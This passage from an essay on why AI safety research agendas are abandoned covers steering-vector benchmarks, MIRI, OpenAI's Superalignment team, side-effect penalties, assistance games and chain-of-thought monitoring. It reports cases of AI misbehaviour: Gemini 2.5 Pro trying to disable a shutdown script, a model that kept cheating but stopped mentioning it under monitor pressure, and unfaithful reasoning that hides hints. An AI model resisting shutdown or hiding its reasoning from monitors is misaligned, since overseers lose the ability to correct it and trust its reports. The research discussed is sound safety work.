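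They also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on ordinary prompts tended to keep working. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the datasets ranked in exactly the same order. On average, though, steering was weaker with the added instructions, and vectors transferred less well when the instructions changed the model's behaviour a lot. This is awkward for safety, because steering is often meant to make a model do something it normally would not.

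Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reused the Llama 2 7B model and 36 multiple-choice datasets from the same collection, so their study partly repeats the earlier one and is not an independent test. They tried seven ways of writing the prompts that produce the vector. All seven worked on average, and none was clearly better. But steering lowered the desired answer's score on about a third of the questions, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. A lower score doesn't always change the model's answer, but at 50% a user can't predict whether steering will raise or lower the score on a given question.

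Braun and colleagues also found a way to predict which behaviours could be steered well. In the toy example, the two differences, (4, 1) and (2, −1), point in roughly the same direction as their average, (3, 0), with cosine similarities to it of 0.97 and 0.89. If the differences had been (4, 6) and (2, −6), the steering vector would still be (3, 0), but the similarities would be 0.55 and 0.32, and the vector would represent neither question well. The researchers found that higher similarities went with larger effects and fewer questions pushed the wrong way. It is therefore possible to check in advance whether a vector is likely to work, which makes the method's failures less dangerous.

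In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable because the same vector is added to every input, while a model may not represent a behaviour as a single direction. His evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three related methods on up to 36 models and also found that results varied substantially.

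### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Google's Gemma 2. The task was to make the model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. The 500 concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope SAEs.

Each method that needed examples got 144 per concept, half of them containing the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept and the researchers put it before the request. For steering, they tried 14 strengths on five requests per concept, chose the best strength and scored it on five other requests.

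A language model gave every answer three grades from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a method that made the model talk about the bridge and ignore the question would score badly. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

AxBench also tested how well each method could detect whether a text contained the concept. The scores below are averages over two layers in each model.

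| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning on activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning on weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
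| Method from *Representation Engineering* | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat every steering method at all four layers. The difference-in-means vector, a close relative of the Llama 2 recipe, scored about a quarter as high as prompting. ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues designed themselves, came close to prompting at one layer of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698) but was far behind on the larger one. Prompting's score rose from roughly 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger, and no steering method gained nearly as much. If that pattern holds, the gap will widen as models improve.

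SAEs did poorly at both detection and steering. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the SAE detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The latents' labels are partly responsible for the poor results, as Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge, because an automatic system wrote them and they often describe particular words instead of ideas. Better labels might help SAEs, but difference in means would still have the advantage of not needing an SAE.

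The difference-in-means vector was the best detector but a weak way to control the model. Researchers can therefore find a direction that tracks a concept accurately and still get poor results from steering the model along it. The same gap between detecting a concept and influencing the model limits what a linear probe can show.

AxBench is a strong test of steering as an everyday control method. Gemma generally follows an instruction to mention a bridge, so prompting was bound to be hard to beat. The benchmark is a weaker test of whether steering can control models that hide information or refuse to follow instructions, the hope that made it attractive for safety, because it did not include such a model.

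### Gemini and the moving baseline

Turner later worked at Google DeepMind, where he and Mark Kurzeja tried to make Gemini more truthful by steering it. Early evidence suggested that the method used on Llama 2 didn't carry over to Gemini 1.5, so they used BiDPO, which trains a steering vector to make correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

On the original Gemini 1.5, a steering vector trained on 256 TruthfulQA questions raised the model's accuracy on new questions by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by only 4. Even a single training step on one question improved accuracy by more than 10 points. An internal team at Google strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt.

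Then Google updated Gemini 1.5. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions before and after the update, with the same 256 training questions.

| Method | Original Gemini 1.5 | Updated Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | about 75% | 75% |
| Examples in the prompt | 79% | 95% |
| BiDPO steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | about 92% | at least 95% |

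The vector worked about as well as before, but prompting had improved by 16 points because the updated model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. The internal team now strongly preferred the system prompt, and adding the vector to fine-tuning no longer helped. The researchers ended the project.

Their review of what went wrong also cast doubt on some of the early successes. A test that seemed to show the vector improving truthfulness elsewhere had its right and wrong answers swapped by mistake. They also concluded that the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was a poor dataset, so the vector may only have made the model better at spotting simple patterns in the questions. That could explain how one question produced such a large gain.

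Turner and Kurzeja called the result "largely negative" and credited Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had been sceptical, with predicting it better than they had. They still had hopes for conditional steering, which applies the vector only to certain kinds of input and so would avoid harming the model's other answers.

The Gemini case also weakens the older comparisons, in which steering beat prompting on Llama 2 and the original Gemini 1.5. At least the Gemini 1.5 result came from a model that made poor use of its prompt. A new method can look useful for a while simply because the existing one has not yet improved.

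### From control method to instrument

Most newer uses of steering don't require it to outperform prompting. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, a prompt asking the model to ignore its suspicion that it was being tested might well have increased that suspicion, and subtracting a direction from the model's activations was a more direct way to reduce it.

*Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* describes a similar experiment on Google's open Gemma 3 27B. The experimenter found SAE latents that seemed to represent suspicion of being tested and intent to murder, and steered with them to change the model's behaviour. The experimenter also checked whether the suspicion latents were more active in less realistic scenarios, to see whether they could measure how much the model believed what it was reading.

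An auditor can tolerate much more unreliability in steering than a developer who wants to control a product, because steering that exposes hidden misbehaviour in only some scenarios is still informative. However, strong steering can damage a model enough to cause bad behaviour itself. Comparing the result with equally strong steering in random directions would help to rule this out.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same idea to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language and extracts the activations automatically. The vector is again a difference between two averages. Developers can subtract it to suppress a trait, including one that fine-tuning introduced by accident, or use it only to monitor the trait. Other researchers made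 ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions, and showed that they could combine traits by adding the vectors.

The AxBench scores suggest that monitoring is the more promising of these uses, because difference-in-means vectors were excellent at detection and poor at control. But the scores don't settle the matter, since it is harder for a prompt to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has put into the weights than to make a model mention a bridge. ReFT-r1 is also a reason not to rule out control, because its vector did more than twice as well at it as the difference-in-means vector.

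Steering research has also continued as a separate line of work. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has an *Inference-time* (2025) entry on steering models at run time, in addition to the 15 outputs it lists under activation engineering. Judging by their titles, only one of the entry's four outputs is about steering activations, and the others concern editing weights, checking prompts for jailbreaks and measuring how easily people can steer the models that score answers during training. The entry's stated rationale assumes that models will not readily deceive people, so it doesn't depend on steering being able to control a deceptive model.

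Activation steering therefore shrank from a control method to a research and auditing tool, but it does not count as a dropped agenda because no single main group could drop it. Turner's team came closest to being that group, but it was still hopeful about conditional steering when it ended the Gemini project. The 2023 papers came from several teams, and other researchers now use their shared method, including interpretability researchers at Anthropic.

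This removes one of the best-known examples from premise 1, leaving eliciting latent knowledge and SAEs as its prominent cases. Someone arguing from turnover could reply that the ambition is what counts, and that researchers gave up on steering as a general replacement for prompting about a year and a half after the first papers. That is a fair description, but it changes the premise from dropping agendas to lowering expectations for them. Researchers lowered their expectations for steering because of comparisons with baselines, and some of that evidence came from people who had hoped for the opposite result.

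## Agendas ended by staff changes, strategy or new kinds of model

Google DeepMind stopped trying to improve sparse autoencoders after an unfavorable test result, and comparisons with prompting lowered researchers' hopes for steering. Other agendas have ended without such results, because the people in charge lost hope or left, or because AI systems changed until the method no longer suited them. These endings are poor evidence about whether the idea was good, and their implications for the field's maturity depend on why the agenda ended.

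### MIRI's changes of direction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older than the field's other well-known groups and has changed course more often. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI described what followed in a January strategy update (MIRI, 2024).

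| Period | Main focus |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem, after Yudkowsky decided that the founding assumption was wrong |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations |
| 2017 to 2020 | New, engineering-heavy alignment research |
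| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

In 2017, MIRI began research into new foundations for AI. Nate Soares, then the executive director, wanted systems that would be easier to align because they did not rest on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights that produces today's neural networks. MIRI kept most of this work private. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress", although it was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

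Soares was unsure whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He was clearer that they had stopped because progress was too slow given how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Lack of money was not the reason, since MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year and saw no need for a formal fundraiser. Some of the researchers left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to different experiments.

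When Google DeepMind stopped prioritising sparse autoencoders, anyone could read which test they had failed and by how much, whereas MIRI's announcement mainly revealed that two experienced researchers had lost confidence. Someone who wanted to try MIRI's approach again could not tell which of the three possible mistakes to avoid. This is the worst ending so far for premise 3, which concerns what later work can use.

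MIRI's work on agent foundations continued. MIRI highlighted two frameworks from its public work in 2020. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. The team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

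MIRI turned to policy in 2023. Its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and some of them found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. Policymakers and the public had also taken arguments about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI's main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher who had co-written one of the 2023 steering papers, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work in support of regulation.

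In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who originally sponsored the team, doubted that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it operate as a separate group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella. MIRI praised the team's work and did not claim it had been refuted.

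A reader raised a weak point in the reasoning in the comments on the newsletter that MIRI (2024) posted to LessWrong. A halt in AI development is useful because it gives researchers time, so an organisation campaigning for one might be expected to support slow research. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though he thought it good that the work existed. He added that MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research. The decision therefore reflected doubts about the agenda's promise as well as about time.

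The forecast behind MIRI's decision to end its agent foundations work was also less extreme than the decision suggests. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6. MIRI had worked on agent foundations for about ten years by then. Someone who expected similar progress over the next nine years had reason to stop, but a single good idea could have changed the pace, and nobody can estimate the chance of that from the past record. One commenter on the strategy update thought that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, too few to justify despair.

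The researchers carried on with less support. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, had not secured funding and had opened a page for small donations. Several former members applied for money together through a new network called AFFINE but received relatively little. When the comments on the newsletter were written, no organisation had taken the team's place. MIRI itself expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024).

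Arb Research's 2025 edition nevertheless shows the work continuing. It lists six outputs under Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism, in addition to those under agent foundations. The edition opens with a passage from Demski, who describes ten years in which collaborators in AI safety drifted apart. He says this changed in spring 2025, when a conversation with Garrabrant suddenly felt relevant to his own research and his circle seemed to have arrived at a shared set of ideas. One participant's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agenda did not end when its researchers' employer dropped it.

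### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. Within those four years, the team was to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people, largely by building an AI system that could do alignment research itself.

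The team's best-known result came that December, from a group including Collin Burns, who had earlier developed contrast-consistent search. People will one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. The researchers imitated this situation by letting a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

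(weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong score − weak score)

The strong score is what the large model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the small model scores 60%, the strong score is 90%, and the large model scores 81% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points in the gap, a share of 0.7. A large model that only copied its supervisor would recover a share of 0. With a model of roughly GPT-2's ability as the supervisor, the researchers' best method brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap on the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer.

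This work was a promising start with a clear weakness, and it gave OpenAI no reason to close the Superalignment team. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, about ten months after announcing it. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike blamed the company's priorities, saying that the team had struggled to get the compute it needed and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as MIRI reported in its newsletter.

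The work dispersed across several organisations. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead similar research, and Sutskever founded a company. John Schulman, who took over alignment research at OpenAI, left within a few months. OpenAI still published a paper on prover-verifier games in 2024, in which a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that between 10 and 50 people were working on weak-to-strong generalisation, including researchers at Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. A year later the review listed only four outputs on the topic, about half the median for an agenda, although it listed twelve under a broader heading for using existing models to align later ones.

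Superalignment counts as a dropped agenda, but the company that dropped it did so in line with its own priorities. Its end is therefore weak evidence about the science and stronger evidence about the field's institutions. A field whose experiments need scarce computing power depends on the few companies that have it, and a public promise did not protect this team. Strictly, steady maturation concerns methods, standards and results, so an institutional failure counts against it only where researchers stopped or lost track of the work. The superalignment research continued at other organisations, with fewer people working together on one plan.

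### Penalties for side effects

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. In 2016 it was the natural setting for safety research, since the most striking AI systems of the time had learned to play games this way. Training optimizes the agent only for what its reward measures, so the agent may damage anything the designers forgot to include in the reward.

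Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room, and the shortest path goes through a vase. Walking round the vase costs 1 point. The robot compares 10 with 9 and breaks the vase. Listing every object it should leave alone is hopeless, so researchers tried adding a general penalty:

R′ = R − λ · D

Here R is the original reward, D measures how far the robot's action has changed the world compared with some baseline, and λ is the weight given to that change. If a broken vase counts as a change of 1 and λ = 3, the short path scores 10 − 3 = 7 points and the detour scores 9, so the robot takes the detour.

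The difficulty is choosing a baseline against which to measure change. If the baseline is the room as the robot found it, the robot also has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If it is what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the robot may reverse its own good work. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that earns its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back because it would have broken without the agent's help. To avoid this, they compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, and measured change by which situations the agent could no longer reach. Alex Turner, who later worked on steering, and his colleagues instead proposed measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Both methods worked in small simulated worlds, and Turner's also did well in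 a larger game.

Attention moved away from side-effect penalties as language models became the most important AI systems, though no experiment seems to have refuted the penalties. A model that answers questions in text has no physical objects around it to damage and no obvious equivalent of standing still, and it has been trained on enough human writing to predict that people would dislike such damage. Arb Research's 2025 edition has no heading for side effects. The closest headings are safety in reinforcement learning, with 11 outputs, and mild optimisation, which tries to build AI that settles for a good enough result instead of the maximum, with four. Turner's work on the penalties led him to a mathematical theory of when agents seek power, a topic that also still has a heading.

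The original problem may return as language models act more through software, where they can delete files or change settings that nobody mentioned. It is unclear whether the old penalties would help there, because they need a measure of change and a baseline, and both are harder to define on a computer network than in a room with a vase.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a robot try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of guesses about the reward and improves them by watching the person's actions. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley developed the idea from 2016 as a way to build what they call provably beneficial systems.

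Its most attractive consequence concerns the off switch. Let U be the value to the person of an action the robot is considering. The robot can act immediately, which is worth E[U] on average, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

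If the robot assigns a 70% chance to U = 10 and a 30% chance to U = −10, acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4, while waiting is worth 7 because the person blocks the bad case. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the switch alone. The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is already certain what the person wants, and it shrinks if the person makes mistakes. With an error rate of ε, waiting is worth 7(1 − ε) − 3ε = 7 − 10ε, so at a 30% error rate waiting is worth 4, the same as acting.

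Language model developers took up part of this idea by training models on people's judgements of which answers are better. The 2024 review describes this as an industrialised form of assistance games. But the usual method learns one estimate of what people like and then trains the model to score well on it. This leaves the model with no uncertainty about the person's wishes that would give it a reason to wait, so the off-switch argument doesn't carry over. When Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to disable a shutdown script, a line in the prompt solved the problem.

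In 2024 the compilers estimated that at least ten full-time people were working on assistance games and learning rewards from people. The 2025 edition lists five outputs, including work on what happens when the AI or the person sees only part of the situation. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, trained an assistant that helps people build in Minecraft without being told what they want to make, and participants needed fewer actions to finish. So assistance games survive as a small agenda, and industry now routinely uses a simplified version of the idea.

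### Supervising reasoning in readable text

Externalised reasoning oversight relies on a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer, to reveal bad intentions early.

Early results were discouraging. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always "A". The models then picked "A" more often, and explained their choice with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern. In 2024, the agenda's silent year, the review had a separate entry for a related proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, with an estimated one person working on it full-time. He suggested using one model to reason, a second to reword the reasoning so that any hidden code was destroyed, and a third to write the polished answer. Developers could then train the answers to please people without also training the reasoning to look good.

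AI companies revived the agenda while trying to build more capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Other companies followed because these models did much better on hard problems. This gave researchers a great deal of reasoning to read, much of it in plain English, and by 2025 many were working on chain-of-thought monitoring.

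Two results from that year showed that monitoring a model's chain of thought can catch a good deal of misbehavior but can also miss some. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. They then rewarded a model for reasoning that the monitor approved of, and under enough of this pressure it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. At Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues slipped hints into questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

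Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on how developers train the model. The 2024 compilers had already warned that language models might lose safety properties such as partly honest reasoning. In July 2025 about forty researchers from several companies and institutes, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, called monitoring a "fragile" opportunity and asked developers to consider how training decisions affect it.

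In September 2026 OpenAI said that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models. This is only one model, and monitoring it may still be possible. If later models follow the same pattern, though, work on monitoring reasoning could shrink because of a change in models, which is also why it grew. Other research would be affected too, since Google DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability counts reading a model's reasoning among the simple methods to try first. Researchers might then return to studying activations, which doesn't require readable reasoning. Developers could also choose to keep reasoning readable even if that reduced performance, so the agenda's future would depend on company policy.

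### Changing systems as an explanation of turnover

Exploration and failure to accumulate both explain turnover by what researchers do. A third possibility is that AI companies keep replacing the systems that safety researchers study. This explains the end of a particular agenda if researchers would have continued it had AI systems stayed the same.

Work on side-effect penalties would probably have continued if a new kind of model had not appeared, since the open problems were interesting and the simulated worlds kept getting better. Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest case of an agenda that depends on the kind of model in use, because one new kind revived it and another may now weaken it. MIRI's agent foundations work is a mixed case. Its mathematics did not depend on any particular system, but rapid progress in AI persuaded its sponsors that it would come too late. New kinds of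 model do not explain what happened to Superalignment, whose leaders left over the company's priorities, or to sparse autoencoders, which performed worse than linear probes on the models they were built for.

One objection is that attributing an agenda's end to a change of systems is only a polite way to describe failure, because a maturing field should produce knowledge that outlasts any one kind of system. This is partly right, since the off-switch inequality holds for any agent that fits its assumptions, whereas a penalty tuned to a small simulated world is of little use elsewhere. Researchers can also aim for durable results, as the Alignment Research Center did when it chose to reason about the worst case, though it changed direction anyway. A change of systems can explain why an agenda ended without showing whether it produced anything lasting.

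The explanation is therefore distinct from the other two, but I would not give it a large share of the recorded exits. 

The annual reviews began too late to record the agendas that language models displaced, and they seldom explain why an agenda ended. The best evidence on whether new kinds of model end agendas will come from chain-of-thought monitoring. If researchers abandon it because new models no longer reason in readable text, even though it still works on older models that do, then the change in models will have ended an agenda that would not have ended through exploration or failure.

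## What "preparadigmatic" means, and how other fields changed direction

Premise 2 is that a steadily maturing field would have dropped fewer agendas than AI safety has. People who reject it often call the field preparadigmatic and consider dropped agendas normal at that stage. The term comes from Kuhn, who took most of his examples from physics and chemistry, so we should check what he claimed before applying it to AI safety. Psychology and psychiatric genetics, which both changed direction often, are closer comparisons.

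### Kuhn's competing schools

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn uses "paradigm" to mean an achievement that wins a lasting group of supporters away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* did this for the study of light in the eighteenth century. Researchers who share a paradigm have learned from the same examples and seldom argue about fundamentals, so they can spend their time on details.

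Before Newton, people who studied light belonged to several schools. One took light to be particles that objects give off, while another took it to be a change in the medium between the object and the eye. Each school concentrated on the observations it could explain best and left the rest for later. Because the schools shared no starting point, each writer "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations".

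In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many theories of electricity as leading experimenters. One group thought of electricity as a fluid and tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most of the next generation of researchers, although his theory could not explain why two negatively charged objects repel each other. They then stopped arguing about the basics and built special equipment to study narrower questions.

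Early researchers also lost information because they did not know what was worth recording. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. The effect looked mechanical, so people left it out, and later researchers recognised it as electrical repulsion.

Kuhn's history gives little support to either side of the argument about premise 2. His early schools disagreed with one another, but they lasted a long time. Competing theories of light coexisted from antiquity until the end of the seventeenth century. Schools disappeared mainly when one of them won, so a field that loses many schools within a few years may be maturing. But there is little sign that AI safety researchers are converging on a few approaches. The Shallow Review's list of agendas grew between 2023 and 2025, though its compilers also searched harder.

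Mature sciences drop their main ideas too. Physicists treated light as particles, then as waves, and then as photons, which have some properties of both. Kuhn thought mature sciences usually develop through such revolutions.

Kuhn also noticed that specialist journals and societies usually appeared when a field first accepted a paradigm. He limited this claim to the period before such institutions gained prestige of their own. The growth of AI safety conferences and institutes is therefore weak evidence that the field has reached agreement.

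### The 1969 postscript

In a postscript written in 1969, Kuhn dropped his earlier view that a field matures when it acquires its first paradigm, because members of even the early schools share methods, beliefs and model solutions. He now held that a field matures when it acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed.

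This is a better test for AI safety than asking whether everyone agrees. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge would fail it, because every proposed strategy had a counterexample and nobody could guarantee that a solution existed. The center's newer contest on random networks comes closer to passing, because entrants can measure their errors and try to reduce them.

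Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024 seemed to pass Kuhn's revised test, since skilled teams kept improving the SAEs' reconstruction scores. But those scores turned out to be a poor measure of whether an SAE had found a model's concepts. A research group can therefore have well-defined, solvable puzzles whose solutions do not bring it closer to its goal. The test shows whether researchers can do orderly work, which is only part of what "maturing" ought to mean.

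In the postscript, Kuhn also attributes paradigms to groups of researchers, which may have about a hundred members, and says a revolution can involve fewer than 25 people. "AI safety is preparadigmatic" may therefore be too coarse a claim, because one group in the field could have a mature paradigm while another has none. He adds that a new instrument or theory developed in one specialty can cause a crisis in another. Side-effect penalties fit this description, since researchers lost interest in them after language models became the most important AI systems.

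### Whether the word explains anything

People in AI safety use "preparadigmatic" loosely. One participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* had no sense that people shared a precise idea of what it meant, and thought most had not read Kuhn. The agent foundations group Dovetail defines it in *Pre-paradigmatic* as the state of a field whose researchers broadly agree on which problems the field is about but have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods.

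Calling the field "preparadigmatic" cannot explain why researchers drop agendas if the dropped agendas are the only evidence for the label. There is some separate evidence that competing schools exist. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, argue that "mechanistic" has several meanings in interpretability because of a deep divide within the community. Researchers also disagree about what interpretability is for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises judging methods against simple baselines, because whatever beats the baseline then survives, whether or not it produced any understanding.

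If groups do not share standards, one group can drop an agenda for reasons that another group rejects. This helps explain why Sam Marks and Neel Nanda disagreed about what the SAE probing results had tested, and why MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations while the researchers doing the work carried on. It does not explain why hopes for activation steering fell, since even people who had wanted steering to work accepted the comparisons with prompting. It also does not explain the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which fell apart over the company's priorities.

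Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the label is wrong for at least one part of AI safety. He thinks mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks. That tradition supplied the ideas that networks represent things, that they spread these representations across many neurons, and that researchers can recover them by looking for sparse combinations.

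Sharkey divides the subfield's history into two "waves", or small paradigms. Researchers in the first, from about 2012 to 2021, mostly studied individual neurons, which proved hard to interpret. In the second, they turned to SAEs and similar methods. Sharkey thinks Google DeepMind's negative results finally pushed the second wave into crisis in 2025. His team is working on a possible successor, parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations.

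Sharkey admits that the argument is partly subjective, and that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it preparadigmatic. In the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a reader asked what researchers should do differently if he was right, and Sharkey was not sure that the question had much practical importance. Another commenter preferred to say that the subfield "lacks good paradigms", which is more accurate because "pre-" implies that a good paradigm is on its way. Kuhn did not promise that one would arrive. He left open whether some parts of social science had acquired a paradigm at all, and he found it surprising that early disagreements ever largely disappear.

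Researchers also can't tell from the label "preparadigmatic" how long to stay with an agenda. Leo Gao, who calls alignment largely preparadigmatic, proposed a historical study of how paradigm shifts come about. In some fields, most shifts might start as small improvements that accidentally uncover something deeper, so dropping agendas early would risk missing them. In other fields, small improvements might make no difference, and it would be better to fund long shots. A preparadigmatic field could be of either kind.

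### Building a safe system

Some people in the field object that Kuhn's examples are the wrong comparison. Physicists wanted to explain light, while AI safety researchers want to build a particular product, an AI system that is both capable and safe. Engineers can disagree about how to build something and still agree on what it should do. Kuhn gives this objection some support. He excludes medicine, technology and law from his remarks on how professions form because, he says, they exist mainly to meet an outside social need.

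If AI safety is closer to engineering, premise 2 looks weaker. Engineers discard designs all the time, and they judge a new one by whether it meets a requirement that the last one did not. On this view, a team that replaces an SAE with a linear probe because the probe detects harmful requests better has simply chosen a better component.

The objection is strongest for problems of that kind, where researchers can test the product now. It is weaker for systems much more capable than people, because nobody has one to test. Researchers must rely on experiments with current models or arguments about hypothetical ones, and they disagree about which is better evidence. The Alignment Research Center chose to reason about the worst case, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team looks for tasks on today's models that serve as proxies for the real goal. So agreeing on the product does not give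 the field a shared way to tell whether a method works, which leaves it in much the same position as Kuhn's early schools.

A mature field may not need a single paradigm. *No one size fit all epistemic strategy* argues that many scientific advances depended on several approaches at once. Kuhn's postscript partly allows for this, with the example of nineteenth-century chemists who used the same laws about how elements combine while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. AI safety could mature in the same way if its schools shared tools and tests, even without agreeing on a theory.

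### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a line of work without needing the whole field to agree. His essay appeared in 1970 in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a volume that grew out of a debate about Kuhn, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Thomas Kuhn.

Lakatos divided a research programme into a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of secondary assumptions, which they adjust when a result conflicts with the programme. Supporters of every programme make such adjustments. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and at least some of those come true, and degenerating if they only fit results its supporters already have. Newton's physics was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet, which appeared in 1758.

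Whether a research direction was sound often becomes clear only in hindsight. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so every atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight came out at about 35.5, and for around a century more accurate measurements did not remove the discrepancy. Then scientists discovered isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights, and Prout turned out to have been nearly right. About 76% of chlorine atoms have a weight of 35 and 24% have a weight of 37, which gives an average of 0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5.

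Lakatos concluded that a scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that scientists cannot use a criterion with no time limit to decide when to stop. This seems right, so the criterion is better for describing a programme's record than for deciding whether to continue it.

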